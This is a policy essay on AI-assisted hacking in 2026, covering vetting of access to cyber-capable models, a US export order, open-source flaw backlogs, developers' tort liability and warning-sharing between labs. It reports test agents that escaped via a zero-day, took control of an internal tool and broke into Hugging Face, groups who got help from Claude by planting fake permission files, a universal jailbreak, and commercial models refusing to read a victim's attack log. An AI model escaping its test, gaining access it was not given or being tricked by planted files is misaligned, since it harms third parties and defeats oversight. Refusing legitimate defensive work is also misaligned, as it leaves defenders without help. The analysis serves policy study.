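A rejected attacker or defender can still download an open-weight model, although the example treats the attacker as harmless and the defender as helpless. As open models improve, failing the check hinders both of them less. However, the developer can no longer monitor a rejected user who switches to an open model.

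### Access for the wrong people and refusals for the right ones

On the day in 2026 that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group was already using it through a contractor's access. Vetting the contractor more carefully might not have helped, because the weak point was how access passed to other people. The NCSC blamed illegal resellers of access to closed models for part of that autumn's rise in attacks. A reseller can pass an identity check and then let strangers send requests, which is a good reason for Anthropic to require separate approval before anyone serves customers.

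The best-documented wrongful refusal occurred at Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in in which a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. An AI agent then collected passwords and keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they refused to read the log because it was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left its systems.

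The attackers in the Hugging Face breach were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they used a zero-day to reach the open internet. These models had some of their safeguards removed, but the defenders were still subject to the full safeguards.

SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". This is a fair point about reading attack logs, where the filter that blocked a victim would hardly have hindered the attacker. It doesn't extend to every task GLM-5.2 will attempt, because attempting a task is different from succeeding at it. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit tasks but captured only about a fifth of the flags, and a stronger model that complied as readily would give attackers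 considerably more help.

Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an incident. The other remedy is for a security team to get approval before anything goes wrong, then try the model on an old attack log to see what it still blocks. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too slow for a break-in that unfolds over a weekend, and on most products the customer's own administrator must then switch on access for staff.

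### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

Governments can overrule all of these choices. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic announced Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter about Fable and Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence to export or transfer the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

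Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to establish every user's nationality.

The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no details. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic believed officials knew of a way to bypass the safeguard that kept Fable 5 from looking for software flaws. If so, the standard was demanding, because AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and no comparable shutdown followed. On 16 June, while Fable and Mythos were still off, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a weaker model that nobody could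 turn off once they were public.

Lawyers questioned the letter's legal basis. Letters of this kind let the department impose a licence requirement on one company without making a general rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a developer exports anything when a person abroad prompts a model and receives a reply, since the weights stay in place and only the reply crosses the border. If that counts as an export, the government can control who uses any closed American model, though it still can't control who uses a foreign open-weight model.

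The department partly relented two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Semafor, 26 June, quoted in Reddie 2026). Listed organisations no longer needed a licence, even for their foreign employees, and neither did Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to the announcements collected in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

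The relaxation did less for defenders abroad. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to organisations in more than fifteen countries. In October, it was still working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and elsewhere. German hospitals and Brazilian banks run much of the same software as their American counterparts, and attackers can target it without a licence.

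The order has ended, but the government still takes part in joint reviews of applicants for Specialized Access. This is probably useful when applicants test power grids, because officials may know things about them that a company can't find out. It also makes a foreign organisation's access depend partly on American policy. Anyone who relies on one restricted model should plan for losing it overnight.

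### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its public dashboard tracks what happened to the flaws it found. Anthropic's figures as of 2 November are below.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
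| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by them | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, so not every row is a subset of the one before it. Still, only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made a less flattering count from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the totals as 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, or about one fixed in every 23. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November,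 Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found both accurate. The 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Of these, 217 are listed as "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of how much safer the software is. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its post with an advertisement, which may explain the tone.

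Neither count includes the flaws partners fix in their own products, where the results look much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in seven months with reports from Anthropic's best models. Companies can assign paid staff to their own code, whereas many open-source projects rely on volunteers who also have to decide whether a stranger's report is right.

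Reports of vulnerabilities are often wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer tool used by a huge number of programs, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Outside firms judged a much higher share of findings valid, 94.2%, but they reviewed only about 17% of the total, and their figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. One project can't establish the true rate, but it does show that maintainers have to spend time checking reports that turn out to be wrong.

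Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October because it had too few people to check them. The new service lets maintainers request free scans and sort the results themselves. This should help projects with time to spare, and others can decline, but it moves the slow work of checking results from Anthropic to the maintainers.

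The delay matters because of the capability lag. Glasswing's members had about 143 days with Mythos Preview before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, well within that time, but there were too many flaws to patch them all. Maintainers released about 90 patches a month over the programme's first seven months, and 4,458 reported flaws remained. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about four years. It should take less, because some of those reports are mistaken and many are recent, but it would have to take a tenth as long to fit within the lag.

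Maintainers will soon be under more pressure to fix flaws quickly. Researchers who find a flaw usually wait 90 days before publishing the details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait only 30 days for serious flaws. A shorter wait is reasonable if attackers with their own models will find the flaw soon anyway. But if a project can't produce a repair in a month, everyone will learn the details while its users are still exposed.

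Stronger models could relieve some of this by showing which flaws to fix first. GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 of 1,724 Linux flaws. Those results are a fair guide to the most urgent repairs, although a failed attempt doesn't prove that a flaw is harmless. Models can also write the repairs, but a maintainer still has to check that the new code doesn't break anything.

Widening access mostly means finding more vulnerabilities, when maintainers already have far more than they can handle. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Additional money would probably prevent more attacks if it were spent on paying maintainers to review and release patches rather than on more credits.

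## Making developers legally answerable for misuse

Developers mostly choose their own safeguards, security and access rules, and they bear little of the cost when they choose badly. When criminals use a developer's model to break into a hospital, the hospital pays for the repairs and the lost days of work. It can seldom recover money from the criminals, who are hard to identify and often live abroad. A successful claim against the developer would compensate the hospital and give every developer a financial reason to take more care.

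The claim would fall under tort law, which covers harm that one party does to another whether or not they have a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that American law has no general exemption for software. The hospital could therefore sue, but the case would be hard to win.

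### What a victim has to prove

The hospital would have to establish four things.

| Element | What the hospital must show | What the developer is likely to reply |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer owed the hospital reasonable care | A company need not protect strangers from its users' crimes |
| Breach | The developer took less care than was reasonable | Its safeguards were as good as other companies' |
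| Cause | Proper care would have prevented the attack, and the developer could have foreseen it | The criminal caused the harm and could have used another model |
| Loss | The harm is of a kind that the law compensates | The hospital lost only money |

The criminal's part in the attack is the main obstacle, because it strengthens the developer's replies on both duty and cause.

Courts are wary of imposing a legal duty on sellers to prevent harm by their customers. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects that courts may have to limit AI developers' duty in some situations too, but calls complete immunity for misuse indefensible. States already disagree about whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings, and they could disagree about AI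 developers' liability too.

The modern trend in the law on causation is to free a developer from liability for a third party's misuse only if the developer could not have foreseen it. Developers have made it difficult to argue that they could not foresee hacking. Many publish frameworks that name it as a danger, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3's exploit-building scores two weeks before it released the weights. Lawyers expect foreseeability to be the main test in AI cases, according to *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean report of a New York Times article. A developer is exposed to liability if it knew of a risk and did little about it, but carelessness may be hard to prove when a model did something nobody expected.

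A developer could still argue that a user who jailbreaks a model breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. The distinction matters for the attacks of 2026, in which groups got help from Claude through a fairly simple trick, planting files that looked like permission to test a system. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, by contrast, took experts. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a malicious prompt can be the overriding cause, but a developer that built an easily exploited tool may still bear part of the liability.

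The attacker's choice of models also makes cause harder to prove. Suppose a closed developer drops its filters and a criminal uses its model to break into the hospital. If a downloadable model would have worked equally well, the developer can argue that filters would only have sent the criminal elsewhere. One developer's open release could therefore weaken a victim's claim against another developer. This argument would help the closed developer less if only the strongest models could carry out the attack.

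The hospital also needs evidence of which model the criminal used. The developer of a closed model may have this in its logs, which a court can order it to hand over. Models that run on the criminal's own machine have the fewest safeguards, but their role is the hardest to prove because they leave no such record. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

Proving that a developer breached its duty of care requires evidence from inside the company. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI labs reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to establish liability after harm occurs. A published safety framework helps a plaintiff such as a hospital, because courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

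Even if the hospital proves all this, it may not be able to recover much of its loss. Negligence law clearly covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If an attack disables a ventilator and a patient dies, the family's loss is covered. The hospital has a weaker claim if it pays $3 million to restore its records and loses a week's income, though courts may disagree about whether corrupted files are damaged property. Most harm from hacking is financial, so this limit could defeat more claims than the argument about jailbreaks.

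### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence law makes developers liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability also covers harm they cause despite taking every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Product liability, which holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products, combines the two standards in ways that vary by state.

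Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only one of the three kinds of liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today. Products liability is uncertain because no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Courts usually apply strict liability to people who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. An activity in common use also doesn't qualify as abnormally dangerous, and releasing models that can hack is becoming more common.

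Product liability would also fail to cover many of the releases that worry defenders most, because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution. It may not cover weights that a developer gives away, and it doesn't cover stolen weights. Negligence can cover both, so the victim of an attack that used GLM-5.3 would rely mainly on negligence in an American court, as would the victim of an attack that used a closed model whose developer had protected the weights poorly.

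### When leaving out a precaution is careless

American judges and economists often express reasonable care as a formula, which comes from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose that vetting the users of a developer's strongest cyber model costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million a year. That is twice the cost of the vetting, so a developer that skips it is careless.

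The formula applies to each precaution separately. If a second round of checks cost another $15 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would save only $10 million, and a developer could reasonably skip it. Costs to others count too. If vetting also kept out defenders who would have gained $25 million a year from the model, its full cost would be $45 million, more than it saves.

That makes negligence a good fit for dual-use models in principle, but nobody knows whether the chance of a $2 billion loss is 3% or 0.3%, and at 0.3% the vetting couldn't be worth $20 million even if it removed all the risk. Some scholars also dispute that reasonable care can be reduced to a calculation like this. A jury would probably rely more on what comparable companies do. Since Anthropic and OpenAI both vet users of their most capable cyber models, a closed developer that let anyone use a similar model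 would have to explain why it didn't vet users too.

### Developers that can't pay or that courts can't reach

The calculation changes if the developer can't pay for all the harm. Suppose it could pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt. Under strict liability, vetting would cut its expected payments by 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. Vetting costs $20 million, so the developer would skip it, even though society would have gained $40 million from it.

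In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed judgment-proof parties, which can't pay what a court would order or can't be reached by courts. The threat of damages has little effect on them, but Shavell showed that negligence deters them somewhat better than strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that vets its users owes nothing if an attack happens anyway. If vetting cuts the risk of an attack from 3% to 1%, it therefore removes the developer's whole 3% risk of paying, compared with only two percentage points under strict liability.

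| Most the developer can pay | Saved by vetting under strict liability | Saved by vetting under negligence | Will it spend $20m on vetting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $10m | $15m | No |
| $800m | $16m | $24m | Only under negligence |
| $2bn or more | $40m | $60m | Yes |

Strict liability makes the developer vet only if it has at least $1 billion at stake, compared with about $670 million under negligence. Ramakrishnan also counts this in favour of negligence.

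In the example so far, victims always win. If they prove their case only a quarter of the time, vetting saves even the richest developer just $15 million under negligence and $10 million under strict liability. Vetting becomes worthwhile only if the developer expects to lose at least a third of the time under negligence, or half the time under strict liability. Google can therefore behave much like a judgment-proof company if victims can't show which model was used to harm them.

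Z.ai's revenue is too small to cover a $2 billion judgment, but its market value suggests it could pay. CAISI put its 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the judgment would equal about 19 years of sales. But the company's market value was $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion on 17 July. At the July value, it could sell new shares to pay the judgment, and its owners would have a great deal to lose. The share price might fall sharply after a serious attack, but even at a tenth of its July value, the company would be worth more than three times the judgment.

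Z.ai could therefore probably afford to pay damages, but a victim who won in California would still have to find assets there or persuade a court in China or Hong Kong to enforce the judgment. If a victim had a 50% chance of winning and a 20% chance of collecting afterwards, Z.ai would expect to pay only 10% of the time. Under negligence, careful behaviour would then save it $6 million a year in the example, far less than the $20 million cost. Z.ai also can't vet the users of weights it has published, so the precaution would be to withhold them, which would mean giving up much of its business model.

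In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between making companies pay damages after harm occurs and regulating them beforehand. Companies often know more than regulators about their own risks, and courts spend effort only on cases where harm has occurred, which both favour liability. The other two considerations favour regulation, because some companies can't pay for the harm they cause and others are likely to escape a lawsuit.

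The case for holding developers liable for AI-assisted hacking is weaker than it first appears. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but liability gives them a reason to learn less. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for a future plaintiff. The arguments for regulation apply strongly here, because the losses could be very large and the link to a particular model is hard to prove. Chen and colleagues, who modeled AI products, similarly find that regulation can work better than liability when the possible harm is extreme.

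Liability is also too slow to rely on alone. A claim can take years to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before a court establishes any rule. Open-weight models catch up with the strongest closed ones within months, so the first clear ruling on a model like GLM-5.3 may come when nobody uses it any more. If forced to choose, Van der Merwe and colleagues favour regulation, with tort law used until regulation arrives and supporting it afterwards.

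### Duties and penalties by jurisdiction

Most of the statutes aimed at frontier developers impose fines for breaking rules, and give a hospital no right to compensation.

| Law | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Does open-weight release change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fines apply to those with over $500m in annual revenue | $1m per violation | No exemption |
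| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | No exemption |
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Removes some paperwork, but not for systemic-risk models |
| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers of products, including software, and often importers | Compensation with no fixed ceiling | Exempt if supplied outside commercial activity |
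| UK general law | Anyone who causes harm by negligence; makers of defective goods | Compensation with no fixed ceiling | Unclear, as is the status of software |
| China's Cybersecurity Law and generative AI measures | Network operators and providers of AI services to the public in China | 10m yuan (about $1.4m) for the gravest security failures | Rules for public services fit published weights poorly |

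SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. This makes previously voluntary promises legally enforceable, whereas breaking the White House commitments carries no statutory penalty. But the fines are small. A developer that broke its framework by dropping the $20 million vetting programme would risk a fine of $1 million per violation. Lawsuits may be a larger deterrent, because a hospital suing the developer could use the violation as evidence of negligence.

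California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the attacks seen so far. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, and it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal directs a model step by step through a hospital's network would probably meet neither requirement.

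The revenue threshold leaves out Z.ai for now. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would reach $420 million in 2027 and pass $500 million only in 2028. A revenue threshold spares university groups and start-ups, which is sensible for most purposes, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to what people can do with the weights it gives away.

The EU AI Act is stricter and has no revenue threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, 3% of turnover would be only about $3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, roughly a sixth of its 2025 revenue. The Act covers foreign companies that offer models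 in the EU and requires them to appoint a representative there, but collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could be difficult.

The Product Liability Directive is the only law in the table that gives victims of defective software a new route to compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer's liability for defective software isn't reduced because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

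The directive would still do little for the hospital. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A patient hurt during an attack might have a claim, but the hospital would not, nor would patients whose records the criminals only copied. The victim also has to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer would reply that a security tool is meant to write working exploits, so doing so doesn't make it defective.

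The open-source exemption depends on whether the developer supplies the software commercially. A hobbyist who shares a small model is exempt. Z.ai gives its weights away but also sells access to the same models, so a court could decide either way. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December, which probably excludes GLM-5.3, published in August.

Britain has relied on general law instead of a statute for frontier models. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective goods, but lawyers have long doubted whether software on its own counts as goods. China's generative AI measures regulate services that companies offer to the public within the country. They were not meant to control someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio.

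### The lawsuits and bills of 2026

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from a test. No human hacker was involved, but this is the closest lawsuit to a case about AI-assisted hacking. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when it disabled cyber safeguards and gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

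Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the timeline in the complaint. Agents used a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet by 26 May and took administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI knew why it was taking the tool offline, it had a warning that would make the later harm much easier to foresee.

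LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame a human criminal. A victory for LASST would therefore help victims of AI agents that act autonomously more than victims of misuse.

The case may never get that far. LASST has to show that it was harmed itself, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It is asking for court orders that restrict OpenAI's conduct, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hasn't sued, which LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributes to "structural reasons".

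Lawsuits over shootings may reveal more about liability for misuse, because a user committed the crime. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, claiming that a warning to police could have prevented it. If courts find a duty in these cases, lawyers for a hospital suing over an AI-assisted cyberattack will cite them.

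AI companies have argued that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that a law shielding websites from liability for their users' posts covers them too. A widow suing OpenAI over the Florida shooting rejects the first argument, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. These defences may not carry over to hacking, because it is less clear how either would apply to a model that logs in to someone else's computer and copies files.

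The Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible consumer harm at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents on 1 October. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on product liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties pushed to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse.

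Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that making AI companies liable for what they build was the best way to guarantee safety. *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026) reports that Bessent said the companies were instead asking for liability shields, or for antitrust waivers so that they could coordinate on safety. The companies take the prospect of lawsuits seriously. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

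### Strict liability for dangerous abilities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that developers would pay for the harm it causes however careful they were. A victim such as a hospital would not have to prove that the developer breached its duty of care, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. Developers would also have a reason to take precautions that no court would think to require.

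Ramakrishnan mainly objects that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for exploits. Defenders send 9,990 of them, gaining $1,000 from each answer and paying the developer $1 for it. Attackers send the other ten and do $100,000 of damage with each answer.

| | If the model answers | If it refuses |
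|---|---|---|
| Benefit to defenders, including what they pay | $9.99m | 0 |
| Harm from attackers | $1m | 0 |
| Developer's income less damages, under strict liability | About −$990,000 | 0 |
| Developer's income less damages, under negligence if answering is reasonable | About $10,000 | 0 |

Society gains about $9 million if the model answers, but a developer under strict liability would make it refuse. Investigators at Hugging Face have already run into over-cautious filters, when commercial models wouldn't read their attack logs. If each attacker did $2 million of damage instead, answering would do more harm than good, and a developer whose model answered without better checks would probably be liable under either rule.

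Weil responds by proposing subsidies for AI development that benefits other people, and Shavell has made the same argument about dangerous activities in general. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about any particular request. A developer with a large grant would still lose money by answering the exploit requests. The subsidy would have to reward answering those requests specifically, and no legislature is likely to write one so detailed.

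A narrower version would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. Attacking a power grid without human help would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in sophisticated or simple code would. Ramakrishnan argues that any sensible line would depend on how much harm each ability is likely to do, which courts already consider in negligence cases. This seems right for courts, but a legislature could still draw a rough line using test results, as long as it moved the line when free models gained the same abilities.

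Strict liability could do the most damage to open research. A university that publishes a model earns nothing from it and can't control what people do with it, so even a small chance of a large judgment could stop it from publishing. Under a negligence standard, the university could still show that release was reasonable, for instance because similar weights were already public. Ramakrishnan expects that as capable models spread, releasing another one may often help defenders more than attackers.

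Strict rules might also send development elsewhere. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that when nobody can predict how courts will divide the blame, developers may hold back or move to a friendlier jurisdiction. Moving would protect a company less if it still sells to Americans, because it would have customers and usually assets in the country. More likely, American developers would stop publishing weights while Chinese developers continued. Attackers would then lose very little, and American researchers would depend more on foreign models.

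### Safe harbours and compulsory insurance

A safe harbour protects a developer from some or all liability if it meets a set standard. A RAND panel, summarised in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), listed safe harbours among six tools for AI governance. A safe harbour works much like negligence law, except that the standard is announced in advance. If vetting, outside testing and secure storage of weights were enough to qualify, a developer would know how much to spend. It could also investigate new dangers with less fear of creating evidence against itself.

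A legal security standard can become outdated. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on an exploit-building test after two months, and a legislature would take longer than that to revise the standard. Courts normally treat following the rules as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, which keeps some pressure on companies to do more. A full safe harbour would remove that pressure. It would be safer to give compliant developers a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could overturn, for example by proving that the company knew its safeguards were failing.

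Legislators would also have to decide what open-weight developers must do to qualify for protection from liability. These developers could never meet a standard that requires user vetting, but a separate, easier standard would protect the releases that are easiest to misuse. A standard based on how much more capable a model is than those already available would avoid both problems, though someone would have to keep measuring the difference.

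Compulsory insurance deals with the developer that can't pay. Suppose the law requires the developer with $500 million to insure against the full $2 billion loss. Without vetting, a fair premium is 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million a year. With vetting, it is $20 million. Spending $20 million on vetting saves the developer $40 million in premiums, so it vets its users, and victims can collect from the insurer if a loss still occurs.

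This works only if the insurer can check the vetting. An insurer that can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both the same premium, and then neither has a reason to spend the $20 million. Insurers would need access to test results and internal security, similar to the access that evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI now have.

Insurers would also have to be willing to sell the cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Ramakrishnan argues that developers will struggle to insure against misuse because the range of possible misuse is so wide. Hacking is also hard to insure because one model can harm thousands of organisations in the same week, whereas car insurers can count on most of their customers not crashing on the same day. Governments could limit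 the required cover or pay for losses above a certain amount, but then taxpayers would carry part of the developers' risk.

An open-weight developer can't lower its premium through vetting. A premium of $60 million a year would take more than half of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, and few universities could pay it. Exempting models below a certain level of hacking ability would protect most research. Above that level, the premium would nearly ban publishing weights for any developer within reach of the law, while developers outside its reach could keep publishing without paying.

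## Sharing warnings between developers and governments

Lawsuits take years, but an attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch to another company's model the same day. That company could act sooner if it knew what Anthropic had seen. Developers, governments and industry bodies have set up several channels for sharing warnings. Most are voluntary, and each carries only some of the information that would help.

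### Four kinds of warning

| Information | Who can act on it | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a malicious user, such as payment details, network addresses and typical prompts | Other developers that run their own services, and the police | Hours or days for an account, longer for a method |
| A way past safeguards, such as a jailbreak | Developers whose models have the same weakness | When they have repaired it, perhaps in days or weeks |
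| A newly found dangerous ability | Governments, defenders and other developers | When attackers have it too, lately after four to seven months |
| An unpatched flaw in someone's software | Whoever maintains the software, then its users | When users have installed the repair |

The times for accounts and jailbreaks are rough guesses, but the evidence on software flaws is better. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to build an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery. In March, the security company Mandiant said that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

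A simple formula shows why delay matters more for some warnings than for others:

share of value left = 0.5^(delay ÷ time in which half the value is lost)

If account details lose half their value every two days, a warning that takes one day to arrive keeps 71% of its value, but one that waits a week for a lawyer's approval keeps about 9%. A week's delay does little harm if the warning concerns an ability that attackers won't have for five months.

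Fast warnings can greatly reduce how long attackers who depend on closed models have access to them. Suppose an attacker can choose among five services, and each takes ten days to notice and ban the attacker. Without sharing, the attacker gets 50 days of use by using them in turn. If the first ban reaches the other four services at once and they always recognise the attacker, that falls to ten days. If a new name and payment card get the attacker past each of them half the time, the average is 30 days. But if the attacker can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, the warnings mostly just make the attacker switch to it sooner.

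### What Frontier Model Forum members share

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Their experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers flaws in AI models (including jailbreaks), threats to the models, and "capabilities of concern" such as offensive hacking. It doesn't cover flaws in other companies' software. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Trying to steal a model's weights clearly fits that definition. A customer's attempt to use a model to hack a hospital fits only if getting round the model's safeguards counts as manipulating it, which it probably does.

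The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members can use the information they receive, including improving safeguards, testing models and preparing for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so members aren't supposed to use a rival's findings to build a better product.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gave the first progress report. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used them to improve their systems. They had also developed guidance and test data for dual-use prompts. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members next, starting with other frontier AI companies.

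The progress report doesn't give the number of warnings or how quickly they arrived. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had described the details of how the agreement was used as unclear, and they mostly still are. The Forum also doesn't name any attacker whom one member banned and another then recognised, so outsiders can't judge how well the channel works against people who move between services.

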